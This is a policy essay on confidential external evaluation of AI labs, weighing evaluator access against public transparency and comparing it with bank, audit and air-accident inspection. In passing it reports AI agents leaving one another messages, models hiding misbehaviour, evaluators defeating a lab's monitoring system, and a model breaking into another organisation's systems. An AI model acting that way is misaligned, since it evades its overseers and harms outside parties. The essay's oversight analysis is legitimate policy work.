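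The dismissals could affect evaluations even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their departure had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. If employees know that colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders, but don't know which rule those colleagues broke, they will probably answer an evaluator's direct questions and offer nothing more. METR's private interviews with Anthropic staff in 2025 would have been of little use if the staff who volunteered had feared for their jobs.

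There was no public sign that OpenAI's cooperation with METR had ended. On 22 October, METR published the results of its three-week attack on OpenAI's monitoring system. The dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty by telling staff in writing, before an evaluation starts, what they may share without asking permission. Anthropic already encourages its employees to speak openly to METR. Its employees would have more reason to do so if Anthropic also promised not to punish anyone who told METR too much in good faith.

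## Whether confidential evaluation opens lab knowledge or adds a closed layer

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest and the full trust of a lab's staff could still leave the public badly informed, because it may have to keep most of what it learns confidential. Supporters of confidential evaluation think it brings out information that labs would otherwise have kept to themselves, while critics think it mostly increases the number of people who know things they can't disclose.

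### The case for access and the insider objection

The case for access goes like this:

1. Labs will not publish everything that bears on the safety of their models.
2. A body that the labs trust can examine what they hold back.
3. That body can honestly report its conclusions.
4. The public therefore knows more than it would if the body didn't exist.

Anthropic made much the same case in October 2026. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it was giving evaluators deep access and having them "share evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

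The insider objection starts from the same arrangement:

1. What the body learns stays under the lab's confidentiality rules.
2. Its experts therefore have to keep quiet about some of the subjects they know best.
3. Readers can't check its conclusions and have to defer to them.
4. The arrangement therefore creates a second group of insiders, and everyone else stays outside.

Brinsa made this complaint about METR's November report on Anthropic, writing that "the public got the verdict without the evidence".

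How much labs withhold can change. When Anthropic refused to give Byrne's parliamentary committee the unredacted November report, it called the redactions "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". If Anthropic is still assessing the trade-off, outside pressure might change it. The case for confidential access is weaker if it depends on labs staying as secretive as they are now.

A trusted body can examine only what the lab shows it. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR had to assume that the company was answering many questions in good faith, and it didn't think its methods would work if a developer tried to game the review. METR relied less on OpenAI's word in the Hugging Face investigation, where it could check for itself that the company's records were nearly complete.

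The conclusion is harder to test than the premises, because nobody can observe what the public would have known without the evaluator. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the November result and thought people could have reached a similar one by extrapolating Anthropic's data on the share of its research that AI was doing. But Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times. If a specialist was that far off, most of the public probably learned something from the result.

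The insider objection is also only partly right. Some secrets expire, for instance when a lab releases the model that an evaluator tested. An organisation can also keep some of its experts away from confidential material so that they can still speak. Cotra, who works at METR, had read only the public report, and so could argue publicly that Anthropic had crossed its research-speed threshold. But the people who are free to speak haven't seen the confidential evidence. In a field with few qualified people, each expert who signs an NDA also reduces the number who can comment freely.

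Readers have to rely on METR's judgment, at least on the redacted parts. Anthropic acknowledged in its letter to Byrne that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

The case for access and the insider objection can both be right. Suppose a lab has published 20 of 100 relevant facts. It shows an evaluator another 50 and lets it publish 10 of those. The public now knows 30 facts instead of 20, but the evaluator knows 70, so a group outside the lab is 40 facts ahead of the public.

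The arguments conflict only over what the lab would have done without an evaluator. If public pressure would have led the lab to publish 15 more facts on its own, the public would have known 35 facts, five more than it knows with the evaluator.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra argued in September 2026 that evaluators should aim for "evidence transparency", which means publishing as much of the empirical evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outside scientists could then form their own view on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluator's judgment, though they would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying.

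Cotra doubts that anyone can "audit" the labs yet, partly because no company has made public claims that cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should produce new evidence by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding creative ways to test them.

One benefit would be common knowledge between companies. To agree on safety standards, labs need to know their competitors' practices in enough detail to try them on their own systems. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share such details privately, and a past attempt at a private evidence-sharing programme between labs ran into these difficulties. Cotra says researchers at AI companies read one another's papers, system cards and risk reports for practical ideas about alignment training and monitoring, but rarely find enough detail.

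Evidence transparency would also let outside scientists join the debate about standards. At present they know too little about the labs' practices to contribute much. They would share the harm if humans lost control of AI, but they have much less to gain from faster progress than lab employees do. Cotra expects standards written with their help to strike a very different balance between safety and speed. This is plausible, though some outside scientists hope to work at a lab, so their incentives may differ less from the employees' than Cotra suggests.

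The remaining benefit is that outsiders could evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a general judgment, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a lab can safely choose a friendly evaluator. For example, METR repeated a miscount of Anthropic's staff survey in March 2026, and no reader could have caught the error because the conversations that revealed it were private.

Cotra isn't a neutral judge of such a norm, because METR already publishes long reports and would do well under it. But METR also falls short of the norm. Cotra admits that limited staff time and redactions rule out perfect transparency, and that METR's Hugging Face report described its methods without giving the prompts or the code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader's interpretation of that report is "about as good as mine".

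Although METR had read far more of the agents' reasoning than OpenAI let it quote, readers of the Hugging Face report could still follow most of the argument from the evidence to the conclusions. They could not do so with the November report on Anthropic's research speed.

### What each reason for secrecy covers

The usual reasons for withholding evidence are that it could help people misuse AI, that it could speed up competitors, and that labs will stop cooperating if evaluators publish too much. Each reason justifies withholding less than it might seem to.

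The risk of misuse is a good but temporary reason to withhold a working method for getting past a lab's monitors, because much of the danger goes away when the lab fixes the weakness. Security researchers often wait for a fix before they publish the details. Misuse is a weak reason to withhold how often the monitors failed, and it doesn't justify withholding the wording of a staff survey.

Competition is mainly a reason to withhold details of training methods, computing power and the obstacles a lab expects to meet. In its letter to Byrne, Anthropic said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and likely to speed up other developers. Commercial secrecy protects Anthropic's income, but slowing the spread of faster methods could protect everyone if faster progress is dangerous. Anthropic noted in the same letter that its chief executive had called on companies to "pace the frontier".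 Byrne replied that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that labs put competition ahead of public safety.

The table gives a rough idea of how far these two reasons extend to different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Could it help attackers? | Could it speed up competitors? |
|---|---|---|
| A working way past a lab's monitors | Yes, until the lab fixes it | Hardly |
| How often the monitors failed | A little | No |
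| Transcripts of an incident | In some passages | In some passages |
| The questions and answers in a staff survey | No | Hardly |
| Training methods, computing power and bottlenecks | A little | Yes |
| A rough figure for AI's share of a research speed-up | No | Hardly |

Competition is the reason that conflicts most directly with Cotra's argument. Cotra wants labs to learn enough about one another's safety practices to copy them, which a lab worried about competitors wants to prevent. Cotra and such a lab could agree on sharing a monitoring system, because the lab has little to lose by it. Agreeing on alignment training is harder, because a method that makes a model better behaved may also make it more useful to customers.

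A lab could ease this conflict by agreeing to release redacted evidence after a fixed delay, since details of how Anthropic trained a model in 2024, for example, are worth less to a competitor each year. The public would get the evidence too late to influence decisions about that model, but could find out whether the evaluator had judged it well.

The competition argument also depends on there being a race. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to jointly regulate frontier AI. To a first approximation, anyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code, and run any experiment that any researcher can run. Each side could then object to research it considered dangerous. Speeding up a competitor would matter much less if both governments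 could stop risky work, but no such agreement exists, and a lab that adopted these rules alone would give its methods away.

The risk that labs will refuse access is a different kind of reason for withholding evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the evidence contains. A lab may threaten to withdraw over evidence that is merely embarrassing, and an evaluator may accept a redaction to protect the relationship, as METR presumably did in its *Frontier Risk Report*. Readers should know when this happens, and evaluators could tell them by stating, for each important redaction, whether they accepted it because of misuse or competition, or only because the lab insisted.

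### What outside researchers can do with the results

An evaluator might publish a verdict that a lab's models pose a low risk without publishing the evidence for it. An outside researcher can cite the verdict and decide how much to trust the evaluator, but can't check the reasoning for errors. If another evaluator reaches the opposite verdict, the researcher can't tell whether the two saw different evidence or interpreted the same evidence differently.

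Outsiders also can't tell when such a verdict has gone out of date, because they don't know which facts it depended on. Even a short explanation helps a lot. In October, for example, METR's reviewers said they agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set the goal of regularly assessing whether "the frontier AI industry in aggregate" poses a significant near-term risk, and evidence pooled across companies suits that goal. Researchers can use the six key findings of the first such assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report*, to forecast how the risk will grow or to choose a problem to work on.

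Pooled findings are much less useful for explaining why things go wrong. If two of the four companies rewarded their models for reasoning that looks innocent, and those two had most of the hidden misbehaviour, a researcher who could compare the companies would notice the pattern and might design an experiment to test it. Pooling the incidents hides that pattern, but consistent labels such as "Company A" would restore it without naming anyone. With only four companies, though, people in the industry might guess which was which.

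An evaluator can also publish a method but withhold the results. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to methods for analysing three things inside a company:

- its records of incidents, and whether training may have suppressed signs of something worse
- whether its agents could get away with causing serious harm
- how much AI is speeding up the growth of its models' abilities

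An outside researcher can look for flaws in such a method before anyone relies on it. Another evaluator can adopt it, which makes results from different labs easier to compare. A legislator can ask a lab why it hasn't allowed an assessment of this kind. But most outsiders can't do these analyses themselves, because the work requires the company's records.

Evaluators can test publicly available models. In 2025, METR published three evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Anyone with the skills and enough computing power could try to repeat those evaluations and check whether METR's methods gave the same results. If they consistently did, that would be a reason to trust METR when it applies similar methods to models that nobody else can test.

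A published method is probably the most useful of these outputs to researchers, though it reveals nothing about any particular lab. A verdict without supporting detail can help a minister who has to make a decision this week, if the minister trusts the evaluator, but it gives other scientists little to work with.

### Do a few insiders take the place of many outsiders?

Most AI safety researchers will never work at Anthropic. They use ordinary paid accounts, and labs' terms of service often forbid what safety testing requires, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. The lab could close a tester's account or threaten to sue.

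*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to suspend the accounts of good-faith researchers or take legal action against them. It also argues that the companies' researcher access programmes are an inadequate substitute for independent access, partly because they aren't independent of the companies' interests.

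*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also by Longpre and colleagues, made a broader proposal modelled on software security. Researchers would report flaws in a standard format, and companies would run disclosure programmes that gave the researchers legal protection. A shared system would pass reports on to everyone affected, since a trick that works on one company's model may also work on another's.

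Confidential evaluators can't test as broadly as outsiders could under a safe harbour. METR has a few dozen staff, whereas a safe harbour could protect thousands of testers with different languages, professions and ideas about what might go wrong. These testers could publish their findings without a lab's approval because they would not have seen any secrets. But they would not see unreleased models or a company's incident records either. The public needs both kinds of scrutiny, and the worry is that labs will offer confidential access to avoid demands for a safe harbour.

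Gyges is the most suspicious of confidential evaluation. Gyges criticises a passage in which Dario Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to slow down. If politicians believe that, they may see less need for regulators or for legal protection for independent testers.

There is some evidence that labs use evaluators to deflect pressure. When Anthropic refused Byrne's request, it began its letter by saying it had given METR access so that an independent organisation could assess its research, and ended by praising its partnership with the British AI Security Institute. A company would naturally mention such things to a British politician, so this is only weak evidence. If Anthropic was trying to deflect pressure, it had limited success, because Byrne asked again the same day.

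The history of access supports the worry somewhat better. In 2024, AI Lab Watch asked labs for deeper access for evaluators and, separately, for safety researchers in general. It wanted researchers to be able to fine-tune the best models. More speculatively, it suggested that researchers who study models' internal workings could send code to a lab, which would run it on a private model and return the results without sharing the model's weights.

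Since then, evaluators have gone from running brief tests to using company laptops. The request for wider access to models' internal workings seems to have made less progress. When Charnock and colleagues looked in January 2026, even outside evaluators had not yet piloted such access on a closed model.

A shortage of staff time could be one reason labs work with so few outside evaluators. AI Lab Watch quoted Anthropic as saying that its early work with METR had required "significant science and engineering support". A lab with only a few employees to spare may prefer to help one experienced team instead of answering questions from 50 universities. But AI Lab Watch couldn't see why sharing a model through an API would be difficult. A safe harbour would need even less engineering, so a staff shortage can't explain a refusal to offer one.

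However, the labs were secretive before evaluators had much access. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size and training details. ARC had tested only early versions of the model by then, so OpenAI is unlikely to have been relying on evaluators to make up for the information it withheld.

Evaluators' reports have also led people such as Byrne to ask for more, and Cotra, who works at METR, is calling for more openness. Confidential evaluation is most likely to reduce pressure on the labs when the evaluator can't reveal what it left out.

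METR's work seems so far to have increased the pressure for disclosure, but nearly all of that pressure is to give information to officials. Neither Byrne's request nor a congressional subpoena would protect a graduate student who finds a way past a model's safeguards, or let that student fine-tune the model. Gyges's worry about substitution could still prove right about access for ordinary researchers.

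### Who has gained so far

The labs have gained the most practical help from confidential evaluation. Evaluators find weaknesses in their monitoring and mistakes in their risk reports, usually before the public hears of them, and the labs can tell customers and politicians that outsiders have reviewed their work.

Competing labs learn much less from a confidential evaluation than from a detailed public report. Companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* exercise could read about one another's weaknesses only in the public version, which pooled the findings. By contrast, any company that read METR's account of OpenAI's agents leaving one another messages could check whether its own agents had found somewhere to do the same.

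Governments have gained a source of information that the labs didn't write. In August 2026, The Next Web observed that all the facts Congress was asking about had come from blog posts by the companies responsible, and that there had been several letters but no hearing or subpoena. On 26 August METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A month later METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

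The attack would probably have led to a hearing even without METR. But METR gave the senators a witness who had seen internal OpenAI records and didn't work for the company.

Outside writers have also used evaluators' disclosures. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) cites METR's investigation as one of the ways the public learned that the Hugging Face incident was much worse than the first announcements implied. The book uses the investigation to support its case that superhuman AI would kill everyone. METR's work changed the facts available to both sides, whether or not that conclusion is correct.

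The November report had a similar effect on forecasting. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, used its data on unreleased models to argue that progress was speeding up. Mowshowitz thought the report had led many people to expect advanced AI sooner.

In these examples, people used an evaluator's findings in arguments and forecasts. New experiments by outside scientists using the findings would be a better sign that Cotra's hopes are coming true, but they are harder to find. Some may be under way, since the reports are recent. But a scientist who wanted to build on the Hugging Face investigation would lack METR's prompts and code, as well as most of the transcripts.

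### The proposal to subpoena Anthropic

After METR published its November report, the journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agreed and thought Congress should ask for the full report and everything else Anthropic and Amodei know about the subject.

*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) describes how Representative Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August for more information about their security incidents. Both companies provided some information, but on 2 September Casar said neither had been as transparent as the members had asked.

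Unlike another review by METR, a subpoena wouldn't depend on the lab's consent, and it could cover matters that no evaluator thought to investigate or that the lab declined to show. METR also wouldn't have to choose between its confidentiality agreement and the public interest, because the order would go to Anthropic.

However, documents alone might not settle much, since even METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. A committee with few technical staff would need expert help to do better. Many of the best-qualified experts already work for the labs or have signed NDAs with them, so Congress might have to ask METR to explain evidence that METR had already seen.

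Anthropic could also become more guarded. If its employees expected Congress to read whatever they wrote for an evaluator, they might write less or tell METR less. That would damage the kind of informal access that has produced some of METR's best findings. The danger has limits, since a company can't develop a frontier model without keeping records of how the work is going. Congress could reduce the danger by asking for those records and not for private conversations between staff and evaluators.

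The other obvious objection is that the redacted evidence could leak. If it really would speed up other developers, every additional copy adds some risk. In Britain, Byrne tried to address this objection by requesting a confidential copy.

Giving a committee a confidential copy would create another group of people who know something they can't share, but it would improve on the present arrangement. The committee could check METR's conclusions against the evidence and tell the public whether they were reasonable, even if it couldn't reveal the details. Its members also answer to voters, and Anthropic can't end their access to a document they already have.

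American officials have begun to use compulsory powers in a narrower investigation. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had ordered both companies to provide records of such incidents. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". On 26 October the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

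The commission can ask whether a company misled its customers, which is very different from asking how soon AI might take over AI research. Its investigations are also normally confidential, so the public may learn little unless the commission brings a case. A congressional committee would have more freedom to publish what it received, and Anthropic would no longer be the only one deciding what to keep secret.

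## Legal access rights and the practice of other inspected industries

A subpoena gets Congress one set of documents on one occasion. A statute could give someone a standing right to inspect the labs, require someone to publish what they know, or do both. Officials who had only a right to inspect could read every incident record at a lab and be forbidden to repeat any of it. If the statute only required publication, a lab could put out a long risk report every quarter that nobody outside had checked.

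A right to inspect would resolve Gyges's objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, but it would not give readers of METR's November report the evidence they want to see.

### Inspection under European law

The EU AI Act contains the strongest inspection right currently in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against companies that supply general-purpose models. The Commission can demand a company's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if it is investigating a risk to the Union as a whole, it can evaluate the model and ask for source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

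The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Because it chooses them, a lab can't pick a lenient one, and the experts don't depend on the lab for their next contract.

But the Act also requires the Commission and everyone who works for it to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If METR tested a model for the Commission, this duty would restrict it much as a lab's NDA does now. The articles that create the inspection powers don't require the Commission to publish its findings. They also don't give its experts a right like the one METR had in November to tell readers that important evidence is missing.

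Members of the public can request the Commission's documents under the EU's general access rules. The Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. A requester could argue for disclosure but would not have a strong case.

Companies that choose to sign the Code of Practice also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models before release. They can skip this step if a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. Because there are so few evaluators, a company could often plausibly claim the second exception.

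The Code comes closest to a right to publish in its rules for the period after a model's release. Signatories give some independent evaluators free access to the model and promise not to retaliate against them for publishing. A company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless disclosure would materially increase the risk. By contrast, OpenAI's published contract excerpts set no deadline for its approval of publication. The Code's rule covers what evaluators discover by testing a model, but gives them no right of access to a company's incident records or staff.

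### Disclosure without inspection in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also state in the report how far third-party evaluators were involved. A lab that used none can comply by saying so, because the law doesn't require labs to hire evaluators and doesn't give anyone a right to enter.

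A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This resembles METR's redaction statements, except that the company describes its own cuts. An evaluator who has read both versions can contradict the company. The state's attorney general can sue over a violation of SB 53, but nobody routinely compares the redacted and unredacted texts.

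The five-year rule may be the more useful half, since it preserves a document that a court or legislature could later demand. How much detail a lab must give about its redactions will depend on how the state applies the law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices here to matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

SB 53 also requires developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The public can't obtain either through a records request. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, but it will anonymise and combine the information, so the report will have the same drawback as METR's pooled report on four companies.

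### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before internal use and again before release, and models would have to meet government standards. Testing before internal use matters because much of the harm described so far came from unreleased models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both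 of these bills rely on independent verification organisations to do the testing.

Government evaluators would presumably be publicly funded. But if each lab chose and paid its own verification organisation, the verifiers would have the same reason to be lenient as any evaluator that wants to be hired again. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills mainly by who tests and who can stop a release, and do not discuss fees or what the testers would publish.

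A requirement to publish deserves as much attention from the SAFE AI Act's sponsors as the power to block a model. The bill would give new powers to CAISI, the institute that officials reportedly told to pause its public reports in June. Evaluators based in every lab would learn far more than CAISI does now, but unless the final bill required them to publish, the public might learn no more about American models than it does today.

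Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to come into effect. If Anthropic's models keep improving at the rate METR estimated in November, they will improve about as much in those 18 months as they once did in three years.

### What the companies propose

Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine both a lab and its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". This would rule out a bonus for a favourable verdict, but a lab could still choose a different evaluator the following year.

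Evaluators who found certain kinds of imminent risk would have 72 hours from the end of their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

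Few of METR's findings so far would have triggered that duty. Its estimate that Anthropic's research had doubled in speed was important, but neither that nor the flaws it found in Anthropic's staff survey were evidence of an imminent attack. The 72 hours also run from the end of an assessment, so an evaluator who found something alarming in the second week of a three-month study would apparently have no duty to report it until the study ended.

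Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill reflected a framework the company had promoted since June. That framework, summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require labs to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator and to publish regular risk reports as well as the system cards and safety frameworks that California and New York already require.

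In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive went further than the draft bill, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training (Amodei, 2026). A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access as one of the proposal's five principles. Anthropic now gives METR such access voluntarily.

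Making that access compulsory would be a large step, but it would leave open who pays the evaluators and what they may publish. Anthropic already uses two funding arrangements, with donors paying for METR's work and Anthropic paying for Accenture's. The obvious model for publication is the terms Anthropic promised METR in October, which include no veto and allow only narrow redactions. A statute would have to spell out these terms, because a lab that had to admit evaluators could still insist on controlling their reports. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

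The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, requires less of them. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the auditor's findings go to the board committee. A company could therefore keep all these promises without publishing any of the findings. The company also hires the auditor and presumably pays for the audit.

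The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". In early December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

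### Bank examiners

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) introduced the comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, which Anthropic has adopted. The table compares METR's position there with three kinds of US inspection.

| | Who pays | How the inspector gets access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examination | Mostly the banks, through compulsory charges | By law, with penalties for refusal | The banks' financial figures and formal enforcement orders, but not examination findings |
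| Financial audit | The audited company | By contract, though a listed company must have an audit | The auditor's opinion, but not the working papers |
| Air accident investigation | Taxpayers | By law, with subpoenas if necessary | The factual record and the probable cause, with a few protected items left out |
| METR in Anthropic's offices | Donors | By Anthropic's consent | METR's report, with redactions in narrow categories |

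Much like Gyges, Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is largely right. Banks fix many problems after a private warning alone, but they take the warning seriously because a penalty could follow.

Banking is also a poor model for anyone who wants the public to learn more. American examiners score each bank from 1 to 5 on factors such as capital, management and loan quality. The score is confidential, and the bank may not reveal even an excellent one. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for examination reports.

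Silicon Valley Bank shows the harm this secrecy can do. When it failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The public learned this seven weeks later, when the Federal Reserve published a review of its own mistakes. The examiners had good access and had noticed many of the problems, but they didn't force the bank to fix them in time. Outsiders who might have pressed the examiners to act didn't know about the findings.

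Bank regulators have two main reasons for confidentiality. Bad news can cause a run, in which depositors withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have survived. Bankers also speak more freely if they don't expect their words to be published. AI has no equivalent of a run, because a model doesn't become more dangerous when people learn it failed a test, unless the report shows attackers how to exploit the failure. Candour matters just as much in a lab as in a bank, but it justifies protecting what employees tell an evaluator, not the evaluator's conclusions.

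Deposit insurance protects bank depositors if an examiner misses a problem. People outside an AI lab have no such protection if a model escapes its developer's control, so they have a stronger claim than depositors to be told what evaluators find.

One banking practice would work well in AI regulation. The Federal Reserve keeps its examination findings secret but publishes the results of its stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. A regulator of frontier AI could likewise keep its interviews and internal documents private and publish every lab's results on the same set of tests, by name, so that customers could compare the labs.

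An inspector can take money from the industry, as bank regulators do through the fees they charge, and still be strict if the inspected company can't choose the inspector. Some banks have been able to choose their regulator and have done so. In 2007, for example, the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its type of charter and so moved to a regulator that had a reputation for leniency and that Congress later abolished.

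### Accountants

A company's auditor has to publish an opinion on its accounts, and the company can't edit the opinion. The auditor can find the accounts fair, fair with exceptions, or misleading, or can decline to give an opinion because the company didn't provide enough evidence. This last option would be valuable in AI, because an evaluator with too little time or access could publish a formal refusal to give a verdict, and readers would know that the lab had not met the usual conditions.

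The working papers stay private, so investors who rely on an audit also trust a conclusion without seeing most of the evidence. They can do so partly because auditors follow detailed accounting and auditing standards and can face lawsuits if they are negligent. Evaluators of frontier AI have no comparable standards, and "the risk is low" lacks the fairly settled meaning of "the accounts are fair". METR agreed with Anthropic that its risk was low but found the company's argument for this inadequate. A one-page opinion would have concealed that disagreement.

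Accounting rules on conflicts of interest carry over more easily. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. American rules also forbid most direct business relationships between auditors and those companies. Under similar rules, Accenture probably could not evaluate Anthropic while running a joint business group with it.

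The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board checks a sample of each large accounting firm's audits and publishes the faults it finds, without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of the firm's general quality controls secret for a year, and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then.

This arrangement is better for AI than permanent secrecy or immediate disclosure. An evaluator who found a way past a lab's monitoring system would tell the lab, which would have a fixed period to fix the weakness before the finding was published. The lab would have a reason to hurry, and attackers would learn little they could use. A year would be much too long at the current pace of development, and three months might be better. For AI, it would also be better to publish the finding even after a successful fix, since other labs may have the same weakness.

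### Air accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) needs the manufacturer's help when it investigates an aircraft crash, because few others understand the aircraft as well. It lets companies join as "parties" if they can supply technical experts, but it bars their lawyers and insurers from taking part. The board leads the investigation. A party may propose conclusions, but it can't veto the report, and it may not release information from the investigation without permission.

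The confidentiality rules restrict the company, not the investigator. In June 2024, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to further information from the investigation after the company gave reporters non-public details about the door plug that had blown out of one of its aircraft in flight.

When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI negotiated the investigators' questions and limited how much they could quote. An aircraft manufacturer under investigation could not have done either.

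The NTSB normally opens a public docket containing its factual reports, which may include test results, maintenance records and interviews. Outside engineers can use the same facts to dispute its conclusions. Of the practices in the three older industries, this one comes closest to what Cotra means by evidence transparency.

The law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit voice recordings, though it can publish the relevant parts as a transcript. Investigators could sensibly treat AI agents' records the same way, publishing what an agent did and its main reasoning but leaving out working attack code. The NTSB can also disclose a company's trade secrets when necessary to protect health and safety, normally after hearing the company's objections. Under most of METR's agreements, by contrast, the lab has made the final decision about what is too sensitive to publish.

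Another rule encourages companies and their employees to cooperate with the board. Courts can't admit the board's conclusions about a crash as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can still admit the underlying facts. A similar rule might make lab staff more willing to talk to evaluators.

The analogy with aviation is weakest on detection. Everyone knows when an airliner has crashed, but Anthropic took about seven months to notice that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems. An AI investigation board could examine only incidents that somebody had detected and reported, so it would depend on labs keeping good logs and having a duty to disclose serious incidents. It would also investigate only after the harm had happened. Aviation can learn from one crash at a time because the harm from each crash is limited, which may not be true of losing control of a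 very capable AI system.

### Grading the assurance

If labs hire auditors, customers and officials will need to know how thorough each audit was. Accountants already distinguish a full audit from a cheaper review, in which they say only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts were wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a report from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, proposes a similar scale of four "AI Assurance Levels".

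The lowest level is an audit of a particular system over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The report recommends the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI in general and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

This scale measures something different from the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose, because an evaluator could examine every part of a model and still have to trust the lab that it was the model the company really used. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report relied on the company's good faith, which put it far from the top of AVERI's scale. A check like METR's later one, on whether OpenAI's records were complete, would move an audit up the scale.

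Readers could infer from a high assurance level that the auditor had good reason for its verdict, but they would not learn what the reason was. An auditor could in principle do continuous, deception-proof work and publish one sentence a year. A law that used these levels would therefore need a separate rule on publication, or labs could advertise a high level while the public learned very little.

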